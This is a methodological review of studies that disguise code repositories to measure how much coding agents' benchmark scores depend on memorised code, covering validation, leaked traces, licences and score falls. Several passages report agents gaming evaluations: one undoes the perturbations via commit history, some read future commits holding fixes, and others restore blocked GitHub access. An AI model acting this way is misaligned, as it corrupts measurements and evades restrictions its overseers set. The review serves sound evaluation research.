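Test results from before and after the rewrite have to be compared test by test, because a rewrite that breaks one test and repairs another leaves the number of passes unchanged. Some tests also pass or fail at random, for example because they depend on timing, so it helps to run the original suite several times first and exclude the tests whose results vary.

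After a physical rename, the result of a test *t* on the original is compared with the result of its renamed version *m*(*t*) on the copy, where *m* is the namespace mapping. Because *m* changes both the code and the test, the test can miss a mistake in *m*. For example, a program's output might contain a field called `page` that other programs read. If *m* changes it to `leaf` in both the code and the test, the renamed test passes even though the output has changed.

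### Checking each variant

For Levels 3 and 4 of SchrodingerRepo, Chen and colleagues require the pass-to-pass tests to keep passing and the fail-to-pass tests to keep failing. But a test can go on failing for a new reason. Their rule would accept this invented rewrite of `get_page`:

```python
def get_page(items, number, per_page=20):
    """Return one page of items, counting pages from 1."""
    if number < 1:
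        raise InvalidPage("Page number too low")
    start = (number - 1) * per_page
    if start > 0 and start >= len(items):
        raise EmptyPage("No results on this page")
    return [items[start]] + items[start + 1:start + per_page]
```

For the first page of an empty list, the original raises `EmptyPage`, while this version crashes with Python's `IndexError`. The fail-to-pass test fails in both, but the issue now describes an error that the agent can't reproduce. Comparing the failure messages would catch this. Writing a fix for the variant and confirming that it passes all the deciding tests shows that the task is still solvable.

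Levels 1 and 2 do not change the real files, so the tests have nothing to detect. However, the reworded issue or the translated code may leave out something the agent needs. Human reviewers inspected 100 randomly chosen instances at each of the four levels and confirmed that both versions posed the same task, kept the same bug and gave equivalent information.

If a random sample of 100 instances contains no faulty ones, the true share of faulty instances could still be nearly 3%, at 95% confidence. That is small compared with a ten-point fall in the resolve rate, but larger than a fall of one or two points. Chen and colleagues also don't say how many people reviewed each instance or how often the reviewers disagreed. Human review is still worthwhile because it can find faults that tests miss, as it did with SWE-Mirror's transplanted issues.

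### Checking the transformations

Mahmud and colleagues tested their 14 transformations rather than their finished variants, which would have taken much more computing to test. They used three projects: SymPy (12,994 tests), sqlfluff, which checks the style of database queries (10,060 tests), and xarray, which handles labelled arrays of numbers (19,917 tests). For each transformation, they rewrote every place in the project where it could apply, ran the whole test suite and compared each result with the original's. No test result changed under any of the 14 transformations.

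This is good evidence only for the code that those tests run, as Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge. They tested each transformation on its own, but a variant combines three. They argue that the combination must be safe, because if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. This holds only if each transformation is safe on any program, including one that another transformation has already rewritten, and they didn't test that case.

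They also did not rerun the tests on each variant, and some variants came from projects outside the three, such as Ansible and pytest. Since each variant gets only one agent run, testing it first would add one test run per agent run, which is probably little extra work by comparison.

Other people's transformations need at least as much checking. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025), found 94 transformations in 28 publications and tried to reuse 39 of them, from four publications that shared their code. They applied each one to functions written in C or C++ and inspected up to 20 results by hand. Although the publications presented all 39 as preserving meaning, 23 of them changed it. One moved a variable's declaration into a loop:

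```c
// before
unsigned i;
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) foo();
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) bar();

// after
for (unsigned i = 0; i < 10; i++) foo();
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) bar();
```

The second loop now uses a variable that exists only inside the first loop. Another tool renamed variables without accounting for functions that contain assembly language.

Most of the rewrites may still have been correct, because Hort and colleagues rejected a transformation if any result they inspected was faulty. They also used some tools outside the setting their makers had intended. Building the project would expose the error in the loop above, because a compiler would reject it. But the results are still a good reason to test a borrowed transformation on the project at hand. The safest changes also tend to hide little. Only four of the 16 transformations they kept could apply to every function, and those four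 changed whitespace, comments or code that never runs.

### Do the changes point to the bug?

A variant can pass every test and still be easier than the original task, because an agent that can see which files the perturbation changed may know where to look.

With SchrodingerRepo's Levels 3 and 4, the altered files are exactly the ones that need fixing. With Mahmud and colleagues' variant sampler the clue is weaker, and a rough calculation shows how weak. Each of its three transformations reaches an ordinary file with its own probability, *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> or *p*<sub>3</sub>, drawn at random between 0 and 1, but it always includes the file that needs fixing. In a project with 400 files, one of which needs fixing, the expected number of other files that all three reach is

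399 × *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × *p*<sub>3</sub>

This averages about 50, which wouldn't help an agent much. In about 29% of variants, though, the probabilities are low enough to bring the number below ten. (The calculation assumes that each transformation has somewhere to apply in every file, and it leaves out the two that plant decoys.)

An agent might notice the altered files from a commit that contains only the changes, from the files' later modification dates, or from a style that appears nowhere else in the repository. In one of Mahmud and colleagues' runs, MiniMax M2.5 was working on the web browser qutebrowser when it checked the commit history, saw that the latest commit had added the transformations, and undid them. Neither study tests whether agents use such clues to find the bug.

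Saving the whole variant as one commit and giving every file the same date would remove two of the clues. To hide the difference in style, the maker can treat other files the same way, choosing them without reference to the fix. If nine similar groups of files get the same treatment, the difference in style narrows the search to ten groups instead of one. This requires much more checking, and Chen and colleagues limited their changes to avoid that kind of work.

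### What still names the original

A renaming tool that works through the code can miss names stored elsewhere. Most of the examples here come from Django.

| Trace | Example | Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git history | Old names in past commits | Start a new history with one commit | The agent can't look up why a line exists |
| Package metadata | Name, version and home page in the package settings | Rewrite them | Other packages may require the old name or version |
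| Installed copy | An unaltered copy among the installed packages | Rebuild the environment from the variant | Test tools may need the original, as pytest's plug-ins need pytest |
| Documentation | Tutorials, release notes and links to the bug tracker | Translate or delete them | Familiar prose remains, or the agent loses useful information |
| Strings | `DJANGO_SETTINGS_MODULE`, or a well-known error message | Change the code and the tests together | Outside programs may rely on the exact text |
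| Licence and author lines | Copyright notices and the `AUTHORS` file | Keep them where the agent can't read them | Published copies must include the notices |
| Related packages | Add-ons that import `django` | Remove those the tests don't need and rename the rest | Each renamed package needs its own checks |
| The maker's own files | The namespace mapping, or a backup of the original | Keep them outside the agent's environment | A translator needs the mapping during the run |
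| Network | The public repository | Block access | The agent may need to install packages |

Version numbers are easy to overlook. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2 inferred a hidden requirement partly from the version of Django it was working on. Django also puts version numbers in warning names, such as `RemovedInDjango50Warning`. A mapping that replaces only the word `Django` would leave the `50` in place.

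A project's dependencies can also identify it. Chen and colleagues leave the names of outside libraries unchanged, so a disguised Django would still list `asgiref`, which the Django project maintains.

### Git history

Git stores past versions of a project, so one command may show the old names, and the history can also contain the answer. SWE-bench creates a task by going back to the commit before a fix. If the copy still includes later commits, `git log --all` lists them and `git show` prints the fix. SWE-bench's maintainers had written code to remove the later history, but it missed some, and they had to correct the code.

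SWE-bench Pro had the same weakness. According to a summary of Zheng and colleagues' *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), some models did almost no exploration before going to the commits that contained the solution. Agents could also reach hidden test data and answer files in their working environment. A namespace mapping left in that environment would be just as easy to find.

*SWE Atlas* deletes the git history and starts a new one, so that models can't look at future commits. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, replaces the history with a single new commit and restores the original only for scoring. Superconductor, a software company, keeps the history up to the commit where the task starts, so that agents can still see how the code developed. It removes everything else, including git's links to other copies of the repository and its record of where branches recently pointed.

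An ordinary benchmark can reasonably keep a repository's earlier commits, but in a perturbed fork they would reveal the original. They contain the original names, and comparing the last of them with the variant would show every change. The maker could apply the mapping to every past commit, but the dates, authors and order of the commits would still match the original's public history. Replacing the history with a single new commit is safer, although it looks odd in a mature project.

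The original and the variant must be handled the same way for their scores to be comparable. If only the original includes later commits, part of the variant's drop in score comes from losing access to the fix rather than the use of memory. This could matter in practice, because Cursor reran SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual with the history removed and the network restricted, and reports a growing gap from the standard scores. Chen and colleagues don't describe how they handle git history. Their translator would show later commits with the new names, but the agent could still read the fix.

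### Network access

Cleaning the local copy doesn't help if the agent can download another one. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* includes the log of an agent working on a Django task. The agent tried to download the last 1,000 commits of the public Django repository and search them for `ExpressionWrapper`, a Django class, but the download failed. The developers of the model Qwen3-Coder-Next removed the links to GitHub from their training environments and found that agents learned to restore the links or fetch the history with other tools.

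*SWE Atlas* left internet access on because its evaluation software required it. A search of the logs found that agents had looked for material on GitHub in 4 of 210 refactoring trials, and all four still failed. Lookups were rare in that experiment, but the Qwen example suggests that the rate depends on how developers train a model.

New names offer some protection, because an agent that searches the web for `LedgerSuite` won't find Django's code, but an agent that recognises Django can still search for it. Cursor blocks network access except to an approved list of package registries, from which agents can install what the project needs. Even that may be too much access for a perturbed fork, because Python's main registry distributes Django, including releases that contain the fix. The block therefore has to cover the original project's package too.

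### What the licence requires

Open-source licences limit how much of its origin a published fork can hide. The MIT licence requires copies to include the copyright notice and the licence text. Django's BSD licence has a similar rule, and its text contains the name Django. The Apache licence also requires modified files to carry a notice of the change. The GNU General Public License (GPL) requires notices of modification too, and anyone who distributes a changed version must do so under the GPL.

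*SWE Atlas* uses GPL projects on the assumption that companies are less likely to train proprietary models on them. The GPL would require anyone who published a perturbed variant to state that they had modified the project, which could alert the agent.

Most of these duties apply when somebody distributes the code. A researcher who runs a variant only on their own machines can generally keep the notices outside the agent's environment. It is less clear whether sending the code to a model company's servers counts as distribution, and that is a question for a lawyer. A researcher can share the variants by publishing the transformation program and the seed, so that other people can build the variants from the original. But the program and seed also reveal the mapping, which could end up in training data.

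### Can a model see through the disguise?

Preserving a project's behaviour makes it harder to hide. A variant that passes Django's tests still has Django's template syntax and handles a web request in the same sequence of steps. An experienced Django developer would probably recognise it, and a model might too.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Mahmud and colleagues report asking a model to identify the project behind a variant, though the question matters less for Mahmud's variants, which keep the project's name. One hint comes from the Django case described earlier, where Chen and colleagues write that the agent kept investigating to confirm that the new names corresponded to "the original display-method behavior". The agent may have recognised Django, or the researchers may just have described its work that way.

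A recognition test before the main experiment would give a better answer. It could work like this:

1. Give the model the variant and its usual tools, but no task and no network access. After a fixed number of commands, ask which public project the code comes from, if any, and which version.
2. Do the same with the unmodified original, and with private projects of the same kind that the model can't have seen.
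3. In a new session, show the model 50 of the invented names in context and ask for the originals.
4. Give the model the reworded issue without the code, and ask for the original file path and fix.
5. During the main experiment, search the agent's commands and reasoning for original names that appear nowhere in the variant.

The private projects show how often the model is guessing. Django is a sensible guess for any large Python web framework, so a model that correctly identified 70% of the Django variants but also labeled 60% of the private frameworks as Django would mostly be guessing. The unmodified originals show whether the model can identify the project under these conditions.

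The last step takes almost no effort and could be the most convincing. If an agent types `QuerySet` when it has seen only `LedgerSuite`, the name probably came from memory or from a trace of the original that the variant's maker missed. Common words such as `query` should not count, because an agent could come up with them on its own.

If a model fails to identify any of 30 variants, the true recognition rate could still be almost 10%, so the number of variants tested also matters. When the model does identify one, the maker can ask it which details revealed the project, remove them and repeat the test in a new session, because the model's explanation may be wrong. The test also has to be repeated for each new model, which may recall more than the last one did.

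How much recognition is acceptable depends on the study. If a scenario presents the code as a company's private billing system, even occasional recognition can spoil the results. In a test of coding skill, the main concern is that the model may use what it remembers. A model can continue a familiar passage of code without being able to say where it came from, so a correct fix in step 4 is a warning sign even if the model failed step 1.

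## How far do coding agents' scores fall on perturbed repositories?

In the four main studies comparing coding agents on original and perturbed repositories, the results range from no measurable fall to a loss of almost 27 percentage points. Rearranging the files around the bug causes the largest falls, and renaming a whole Python project causes the next largest. Small rewrites of individual statements usually lower an agent's score by only a few points. On renamed Java projects, two commercial agents did about as well as on the originals, although the scoring in that study could hide a fall.

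### Renaming a whole project

Chen and colleagues tested SchrodingerRepo with four models on SWE-bench Verified. Every model used mini-SWE-agent's command line, with randomness turned down as far as possible and a limit of 250 actions per task. Three of the models attempted all 500 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted only the 300 tasks for which the researchers' earlier questioning had produced the strongest evidence of leakage. These are the results with all four levels of change switched on:

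| Model | Tasks | Resolve rate | Actions per task | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 500 | 44.6% → 36.2% | 20 → 33 | 178,000 → 466,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 46.8% → 35.6% | 11 → 20 | 66,000 → 234,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 500 | 72.8% → 66.8% | 46 → 100 | 1.05 million → 3.70 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 300 | 56.7% → 42.3% | 51 → 92 | 1.14 million → 2.69 million |

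On the full benchmark, the models' scores fall by 6.0 to 11.2 points. Gemini's score falls the most, by 14.4 points, but it was tested on only 300 tasks. Chen and colleagues don't give the other models' scores on those tasks, so Gemini's larger fall may be due to the model or to the choice of tasks.

They also tested three of the models with one level switched on at a time. These are the falls in percentage points:

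| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: reworded issue | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Level 2: new names and paths | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Level 3: reordered definitions | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Level 4: rewritten code near the bug | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| All four levels | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

New names account for most of the fall in scores. Adding the other three levels to the new names lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by another 4.8 points and GPT-5.1's by one point, but did not lower DeepSeek's. Only the GPT-5.4-mini result gives much support to Chen and colleagues' conclusion that models' familiarity with a project is spread over several levels.

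Level 2 renamed the whole project, while Levels 3 and 4 changed only the files or passages that the reference fix touches. Rewriting the whole project might have lowered the models' scores more, so these results don't show that names matter more than structure in general.

The same changes had a smaller effect on SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about repositories. Chen and colleagues used 144 questions about three projects (Conan, Reflex and Streamlink). GPT-5.4-mini's average answer score fell from 70.35 to 65.71, and new names alone lowered it by 3.95 points. DeepSeek's score fell only slightly, from 72.97 to 72.42, but it took 43% more actions. An agent answering a question has to find and understand the relevant code, but it doesn't have to edit anything or pass any tests, so it can fail at fewer steps.

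### Rearranging the files around the bug

Li and colleagues used the same benchmark, scaffold and limit of 250 actions, and found that scores fell much further when they combined the three changes described earlier: indirect imports, a disguised target file with fakes beside it, and constants moved into data files.

To check that each task was still solvable, they applied the reference fix to the original project, made the same changes to the result, and confirmed that the fail-to-pass tests passed. All eight models did worse on the perturbed tasks:

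| Model | Original | Perturbed | Fall in points | Files opened per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.2% | 42.6% | 26.6 | 4.7 → 26.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 18.2% | 20.2 | 1.7 → 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 52.0% | 18.0 | 4.7 → 14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 54.4% | 16.2 | 17.3 → 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 49.0% | 16.0 | 2.8 → 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8% | 53.4% | 14.4 | 2.5 → 11.9 |
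| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 12.8 | 2.2 → 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 63.2% | 12.0 | 2.2 → 6.8 |

The average resolve rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. The smallest fall in the table, 12.0 points, is larger than any fall that Chen and colleagues measured on all 500 tasks.

Perturbation also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3-Coder-Next was fifth of the eight on the original tasks and seventh on the perturbed ones. It lost the most points, even though it opened more files than any other model on the perturbed tasks.

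Li and colleagues then tested each change separately. Each one lowered the resolve rate, and the three together lowered it further than any one alone.

Scores fell proportionally more on tasks whose reference fix spans several files. The eight models' average resolve rate on those tasks fell from 34.8% to 17.9%. The drop in percentage points was about the same as on the whole benchmark, but it was nearly half of the original score.

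The paper's abstract also gives a fall from 66.8% to 25.3%, but this doesn't measure how much perturbation lowers a repair score. In most of the tasks behind the lower figure, the agent had to do something in the perturbed repository other than repair the original bug, such as restore a missing link in a chain of imports or work out which of several similar files the program loads. The comparison does show that these tasks are hard.

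### Rewriting individual statements

Mahmud and colleagues made smaller changes and measured their effects more carefully. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.6-27B on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. Each model ran in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a scaffold with more tools that can delegate work to subagents, which made 16 configurations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In each configuration, the agent attempted each task 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants, for a total of 17,280 runs.

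The resolve rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations. In six of them, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the fall. The largest average fall was 6.7 points, for Opus in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, and the average over all 16 configurations was about 2.2 points. The score rose in the other three configurations, by less than a point in each.

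No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 in OpenCode, while MiniMax lost 2.7 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 in OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the model, the scaffold and the tasks together, a pattern they call a jagged frontier.

They also say that the simpler scaffold is more robust, but the evidence for this is weaker. These are the average falls for the four models, in percentage points:

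| Tasks | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.34 | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1.88 | 3.65 |

The gap is only half a point on Verified. It is larger on Pro, but reversed for Opus, which lost the most of any model in mini-SWE-agent and the least in OpenCode. The pattern may be real, but two scaffolds and four models aren't enough to establish it.

Three of the 26 Pro tasks account for about two-thirds of the largest fall, Opus's 6.7 points. On the other 23, its score fell by about 2.5 points on average. Its biggest loss, 50 points, was on a task from Element Web, a chat program written mostly in TypeScript. The transformations apply only to Python, so they can't have touched most of that project. It's hard to see how they could have caused such a large loss, and chance or a fault in the set-up seems at least as likely. Without that task, Opus's average fall would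 be about 5 points.

Some tasks also became easier for no obvious reason. MiniMax in OpenCode scored 55 points higher on the altered version of a task from seaborn, a Python charting library. Of the 432 combinations of task and configuration, 144 got worse, 79 improved and the rest stayed the same. The overall shift towards failure is fairly convincing, but the result for any one task is weak evidence.

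The choice of tasks also limits the findings. Mahmud and colleagues included only tasks that Opus 4.5 had already solved, so that scores had room to fall. Average resolve rates on the original repositories were between 76% and 89%. Harder tasks are probably underrepresented, and an extra obstacle might turn success into failure more often on those.

The researchers also analysed 20 runs by hand, aided by event summaries from a language model, to see how the changes affected the agents. In one, Opus searched an Openlibrary repository for a word from the issue and was misled by planted strings that contained it. In another, Kimi broke a test in pytest, blamed a string that the perturbation had split in two, and submitted its faulty patch without investigating further.

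### Renamed Java projects

Drăgoi tested two commercial agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and Codex (running GPT-5.1-Codex), with their usual tools. The 25 tasks came from two Java projects, Google's client library for its storage service and Yasson, which converts Java objects to and from the JSON data format. Codex attempted 24 of the tasks. Each agent ran ten times on the original repository and ten times on each of three variants. The first variant had new names, the second also had rewritten control flow, and the third had both changes plus reordered methods.

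When Drăgoi compared each variant's average score with the original's, none of the changes was statistically significant:

| Agent | Original score | New names | And control flow | And method order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 89.7 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| Codex | 87.6 | −0.3 | +1.3 | +0.1 |

A separate test, based only on how the four versions ranked on each task, did find one significant difference. Claude Code did better on the variant with all three kinds of change than on the original. Drăgoi suggests that the agent explored the altered code more and so had more of the relevant code in view.

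Claude Code's average score rose mostly because fewer runs ended with code that didn't compile, which scored zero. About ten runs ended this way on the original repositories and about four on the renamed ones. Excluding such runs, every variant's average score was within 0.3 points of the original for both agents.

A comparison that finds no significant difference may have too few runs to detect one. Drăgoi therefore also ran an *equivalence test*, which starts from the assumption that two scores differ by more than a chosen margin, here 2.5 points. The scores count as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. Claude Code's scores passed this test on 19 of 25 tasks and Codex's on 13 of 24. The other results were inconclusive because the scores varied too much from run to run.

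The main weakness is that the score is the share of a task's tests that pass, not a resolve rate, and most tasks have between 100 and 400 tests. Suppose a task has 200 tests, of which two are fail-to-pass. A patch that leaves the bug in place but breaks nothing passes 198 tests and scores 99. If an agent went from always fixing this bug to never fixing it, its score would fall by only one point, well within the 2.5-point margin. The results show that the renaming rarely caused widespread damage, but they are much weaker evidence that the agents fixed as many bugs as before.

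Drăgoi contrasts the agents' results with those of De Koning and colleagues, who asked seven models to repair Java code without tools. All seven succeeded less often on altered code, with relative drops ranging from 4.1% for GPT-4o to 16.0% for Llama 3.1. Drăgoi suggests that agents do better because they can read the altered code, run it and correct their mistakes. That is plausible, but the agents also used newer models and worked on different tasks.

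### The results side by side

| Study | What changed | Tasks | Agents | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Imports, the file to fix and constants | 500 | 8 models, 1 scaffold | Fell 12.0 to 26.6 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Issue text, names, order and code | 500, or 300 for Gemini | 4 models, 1 scaffold | Fell 6.0 to 14.4 points |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Three of 14 small rewrites | 54 | 4 models, 2 scaffolds | From a rise of under 1 point to a fall of 6.7 |
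| Drăgoi | Names, control flow and method order | 25, or 24 for Codex | 2 commercial agents | From a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 2.6, in tests passed |

The small *AgentXploit* test described earlier also found only a slight fall, from 71.7% to 68.3%.

Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable, even when the studies share a benchmark and a scaffold. GPT-5.1 resolved 44.6% of the original tasks in Chen and colleagues' study, while the older GPT-5 resolved 65.0% in Li and colleagues' study. Different settings, such as how long the model may reason before it acts, might explain the gap. The original score also matters when comparing falls, because a fall of 8 points is proportionally larger from 45% than from 73%.

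The most puzzling contrast is between Drăgoi's results and those of Chen and colleagues, because both studies renamed projects and tested a version of GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues measured a fall of 7.4 points from new names alone, while Drăgoi measured almost none. But nearly everything else about the studies differed. Drăgoi used synonyms, kept some of the original names, renamed only the files near the bug, and gave the agents more tools. Drăgoi's benchmark tasks were also in another language, and the scoring was more forgiving. Running Codex on SchrodingerRepo's variants, or scoring Drăgoi's existing runs by resolve rate, would help narrow down the explanation.

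The oldest model in these studies is GPT-4.1, from April 2025. The newer ones include GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the Qwen3.6 models from 2026. None of the four studies includes Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5, the models that reproduced the most original code in *E2E-SWE*. Their scores could fall further, because they have more to recall, or less, because they are better at working in unfamiliar code.

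### How much of a fall could be noise?

An agent can fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next even if the repository hasn't changed. Drăgoi found that scores on a single task varied between runs by an average standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. Both figures are larger than any average difference between the original and altered repositories. Failed compilation causes much of this variation. If nine runs score 94 and a tenth fails to compile and scores 0, the average is 84.6.

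Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise, but slowly. With ten runs on each version of a task, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 1.6 points for Claude Code and 4.7 for Codex. Codex's standard error on a typical task is nearly twice the 2.5-point margin, so it isn't surprising that the equivalence test was inconclusive for almost half of its tasks.

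Results on perturbed repositories also vary because some variants are harder than others. The formula from Mahmud and colleagues, introduced earlier, gives the variance of the estimated resolve rate:

Var = (*K*σ² + ν) / *R*

Here σ² is the variance between variants, ν is the variance between runs on the same variant, *R* is the total number of runs, and *K* is the number of runs on each variant.

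Suppose σ² is 0.02, so that the chance of success typically differs from the average by about 14 points from one variant to another, and ν is 0.15. With 20 runs to spend, the standard errors are:

| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 variants, one run each (*K* = 1) | √((0.02 + 0.15) / 20) | 9.2 points |
| 4 variants, five runs each (*K* = 5) | √((0.10 + 0.15) / 20) | 11.2 points |

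Someone who ran each variant five times would need about 30 runs to match the precision of 20 single runs.

Repeated runs still help measure how much the variants differ. A single run on each can't distinguish an unusually hard variant from an unlucky attempt, because σ² + ν always equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average resolve rate. In the example the sum is 0.17, which fits a resolve rate of about 78% whether the variation comes from the variants or from the agent.

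The score on the original repository is uncertain too. If the agent solves the original task 80% of the time, 20 runs give a standard error of 8.9 points. Combining this with the variants' standard error of 9.2 points gives a standard error of 12.8 points for the fall in score, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 25 points either way. Mahmud and colleagues also report that, for a single task, only a swing of roughly 25 points or more can be told apart from chance.

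Averaging over many tasks makes it possible to detect smaller falls. With 26 tasks like this one, the interval shrinks to about 5 points either way, enough to detect a fall of 6.7 points but not one of 2. Detecting a 2-point fall would take about 160 tasks with 40 runs each, or 6,400 runs per agent. The same number of runs could cover 320 tasks, with ten runs on each original and ten on its variants. The precision would be about the same for those tasks, and the larger set would represent the benchmark better.

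Drăgoi's design used only one variant of each kind per task, so if a task received an unusually confusing set of names, all ten runs used those names. Repeating the runs doesn't fix this weakness. With the values in the example, ten runs on one variant give a standard error of 18.7 points for a resolve rate, compared with 13.0 for one run on each of ten variants.

The precision of SchrodingerRepo's results is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues write that each score averages three variants of every task, but every resolve rate they report on SWE-bench Verified matches a whole number of solved tasks, such as 181 out of 500 for 36.2%. Averages over three runs would usually include fractions of a task, so the figures may come from single runs or from another way of combining the three.

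If the scores come from single runs, the values in the example give an interval of about 5 points either way for a fall measured on 500 tasks. The falls with all levels switched on and the falls from new names alone are larger than that, but the six falls at Levels 3 and 4 are smaller, between 0.8 and 3.4 points. Chen and colleagues report three of those six as statistically significant. That could be right, because they turned randomness down and their agents' results may have varied less than in the example.

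### The extra work agents do

An agent can solve a perturbed task but need far more work to do so. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, switching on all levels of perturbation raised the average number of actions by 62% to 116% and the number of input tokens by 136% to 255%. Tokens rise faster than actions partly because the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step, so every extra file the agent reads adds input tokens to all later steps.

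The agents spent more than 80% of their extra actions navigating, searching, reading and probing rather than editing or testing. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched, while DeepSeek spent almost a third of its extra actions running small pieces of code.

Chen and colleagues suggest that agents that explore more lose fewer points, since DeepSeek took many more actions than the GPT models and its score fell the least. Their Gemini result doesn't fit this pattern, because Gemini took even more actions than DeepSeek on the original tasks and lost the most points, though on a different selection of tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next's result in the experiment by Li and colleagues is another counterexample.

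An agent that needs extra actions on a perturbed repository can fail because it reaches a limit on actions. Chen and colleagues stopped each run after 250 actions, and one of the perturbed Django runs described earlier used 217. They don't report how many runs reached the limit. It would help to count those runs separately in any repeat of the experiment, because an agent that runs out of actions might have solved the task with a higher limit.

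Smaller changes to the code have smaller effects on cost. Mahmud and colleagues compared only successful runs so that long failures wouldn't inflate the result. On SWE-bench Verified, cost rose by 4.0% to 22.9% in all eight configurations. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly changed in mini-SWE-agent.

Counting steps alone can be misleading. On the altered Verified tasks, Opus in mini-SWE-agent took about 20% fewer steps than on the originals, but it wrote more than twice as much per step, and the total cost rose by 4.0%.

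Drăgoi found no significant change in cost, and the average cost stayed within 7% of the original for every variant. With all three kinds of change applied, both agents read about 15% more lines and made about 14% more searches. Only Claude Code's increase in lines read was statistically significant, and it was measured on the 13 tasks with complete records.

Token use can also vary widely between runs on the same code. In ten runs on one altered Yasson task, Codex used between 1.7 million and 19.1 million tokens, with the same score each time. Comparing one run on the original with one on the variant would therefore show almost nothing about how perturbation affects token use.

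Measuring small effects takes a lot of money and computing time, even with a few dozen tasks. Drăgoi's runs cost about $1,200 in model fees and took more than 570 hours of computing, about 425 of them spent building the projects and running their tests.

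## Does the fall measure lost memory or added difficulty?

When an agent does worse on a perturbed repository, it may have lost the help of what it remembered, or the changes may have made the code harder for anyone to work with. In principle, a comparison can separate the two. Researchers would make the same changes to projects the model knows and to projects it has never seen. Memory of the project can't help on the unseen ones, so any fall there must come from added difficulty. If the changes add the same difficulty everywhere, the extra fall on the familiar projects comes from memory:

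memory's part = (fall on familiar code) − (fall on unfamiliar code)

Suppose perturbing the repositories lowers an agent's resolve rate from 60% to 48% on familiar projects and from 40% to 35% on unfamiliar ones. If the added difficulty lowers both scores by the same number of points, it explains 5 of the 12 points lost on familiar projects, and lost memory explains the other 7. If it lowers both scores by the same fraction, an eighth, it explains 7.5 points and lost memory explains 4.5. We can't tell from these figures which assumption is right, so the comparison works best when the two original scores are close.

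The two sets of projects also need to be alike in other ways. Famous projects probably have better names and documentation than obscure ones, so renaming would remove more useful information from them, and the subtraction would wrongly count that loss as lost memory. The opposite error occurs if the model still recognises the altered project and keeps using its memory, because the fall then understates how much memory had helped.

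### A control with new tasks

Chen and colleagues ran a version of this comparison for SchrodingerRepo. They took 110 tasks from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, all created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, the only model they tested this way. It resolved 19 of the original tasks (17.27%) and the same share with all four levels of change applied. On SWE-bench Verified, the same changes had lowered its score from 46.8% to 35.6%. They conclude that SchrodingerRepo mainly removes familiar cues and doesn't make the tasks harder.

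Nineteen solved tasks are too few to support that conclusion. On SWE-bench Verified, the model lost 24% of its original score. Losing the same share of 17.27% would be a fall of only about 4 points, or four to five tasks. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval around the observed difference of zero is about 10 points either way:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.1727 × 0.8273 / 110) ≈ 0.10

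The result therefore doesn't rule out a fall twice as large as the one to look for. Subtracting the control's fall from the fall on SWE-bench Verified gives an estimated fall of 11.2 points from lost memory, but the interval extends nearly 12 points either way, so it just includes zero.

A task-by-task comparison could be more precise because the agent attempted the same tasks in both conditions. If it lost six tasks and gained six others, the interval would shrink to about 6 points either way. If it solved the same 19 tasks both times, the evidence would be even stronger. Chen and colleagues don't report how many tasks had different outcomes in the two conditions.

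The amount of work the agent did is more informative than its score. On SWE-bench Verified, the changes raised the number of actions GPT-5.4-mini took by 76% and its input tokens by 255%. On the new tasks, the increases were 8% and 22%. If the invented names were harder to work with, or if the translator often returned faulty search results, the agent should have had to do much more work on the new tasks too. Chen and colleagues also write that effort rose more in older, widely used repositories, as the memory explanation predicts, but they give no figures.

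The difference in effort could have other causes. The agent failed more than four in five of the new tasks, and an agent that gives up early doesn't take many extra actions. The new tasks may also come from smaller projects, where a list of the files is enough to find the right one.

Another weakness of the control, common to post-cutoff tasks, is that the model may already know the project. The control therefore mostly tests memory of the task, rather than the memory of the project that new names mostly target.

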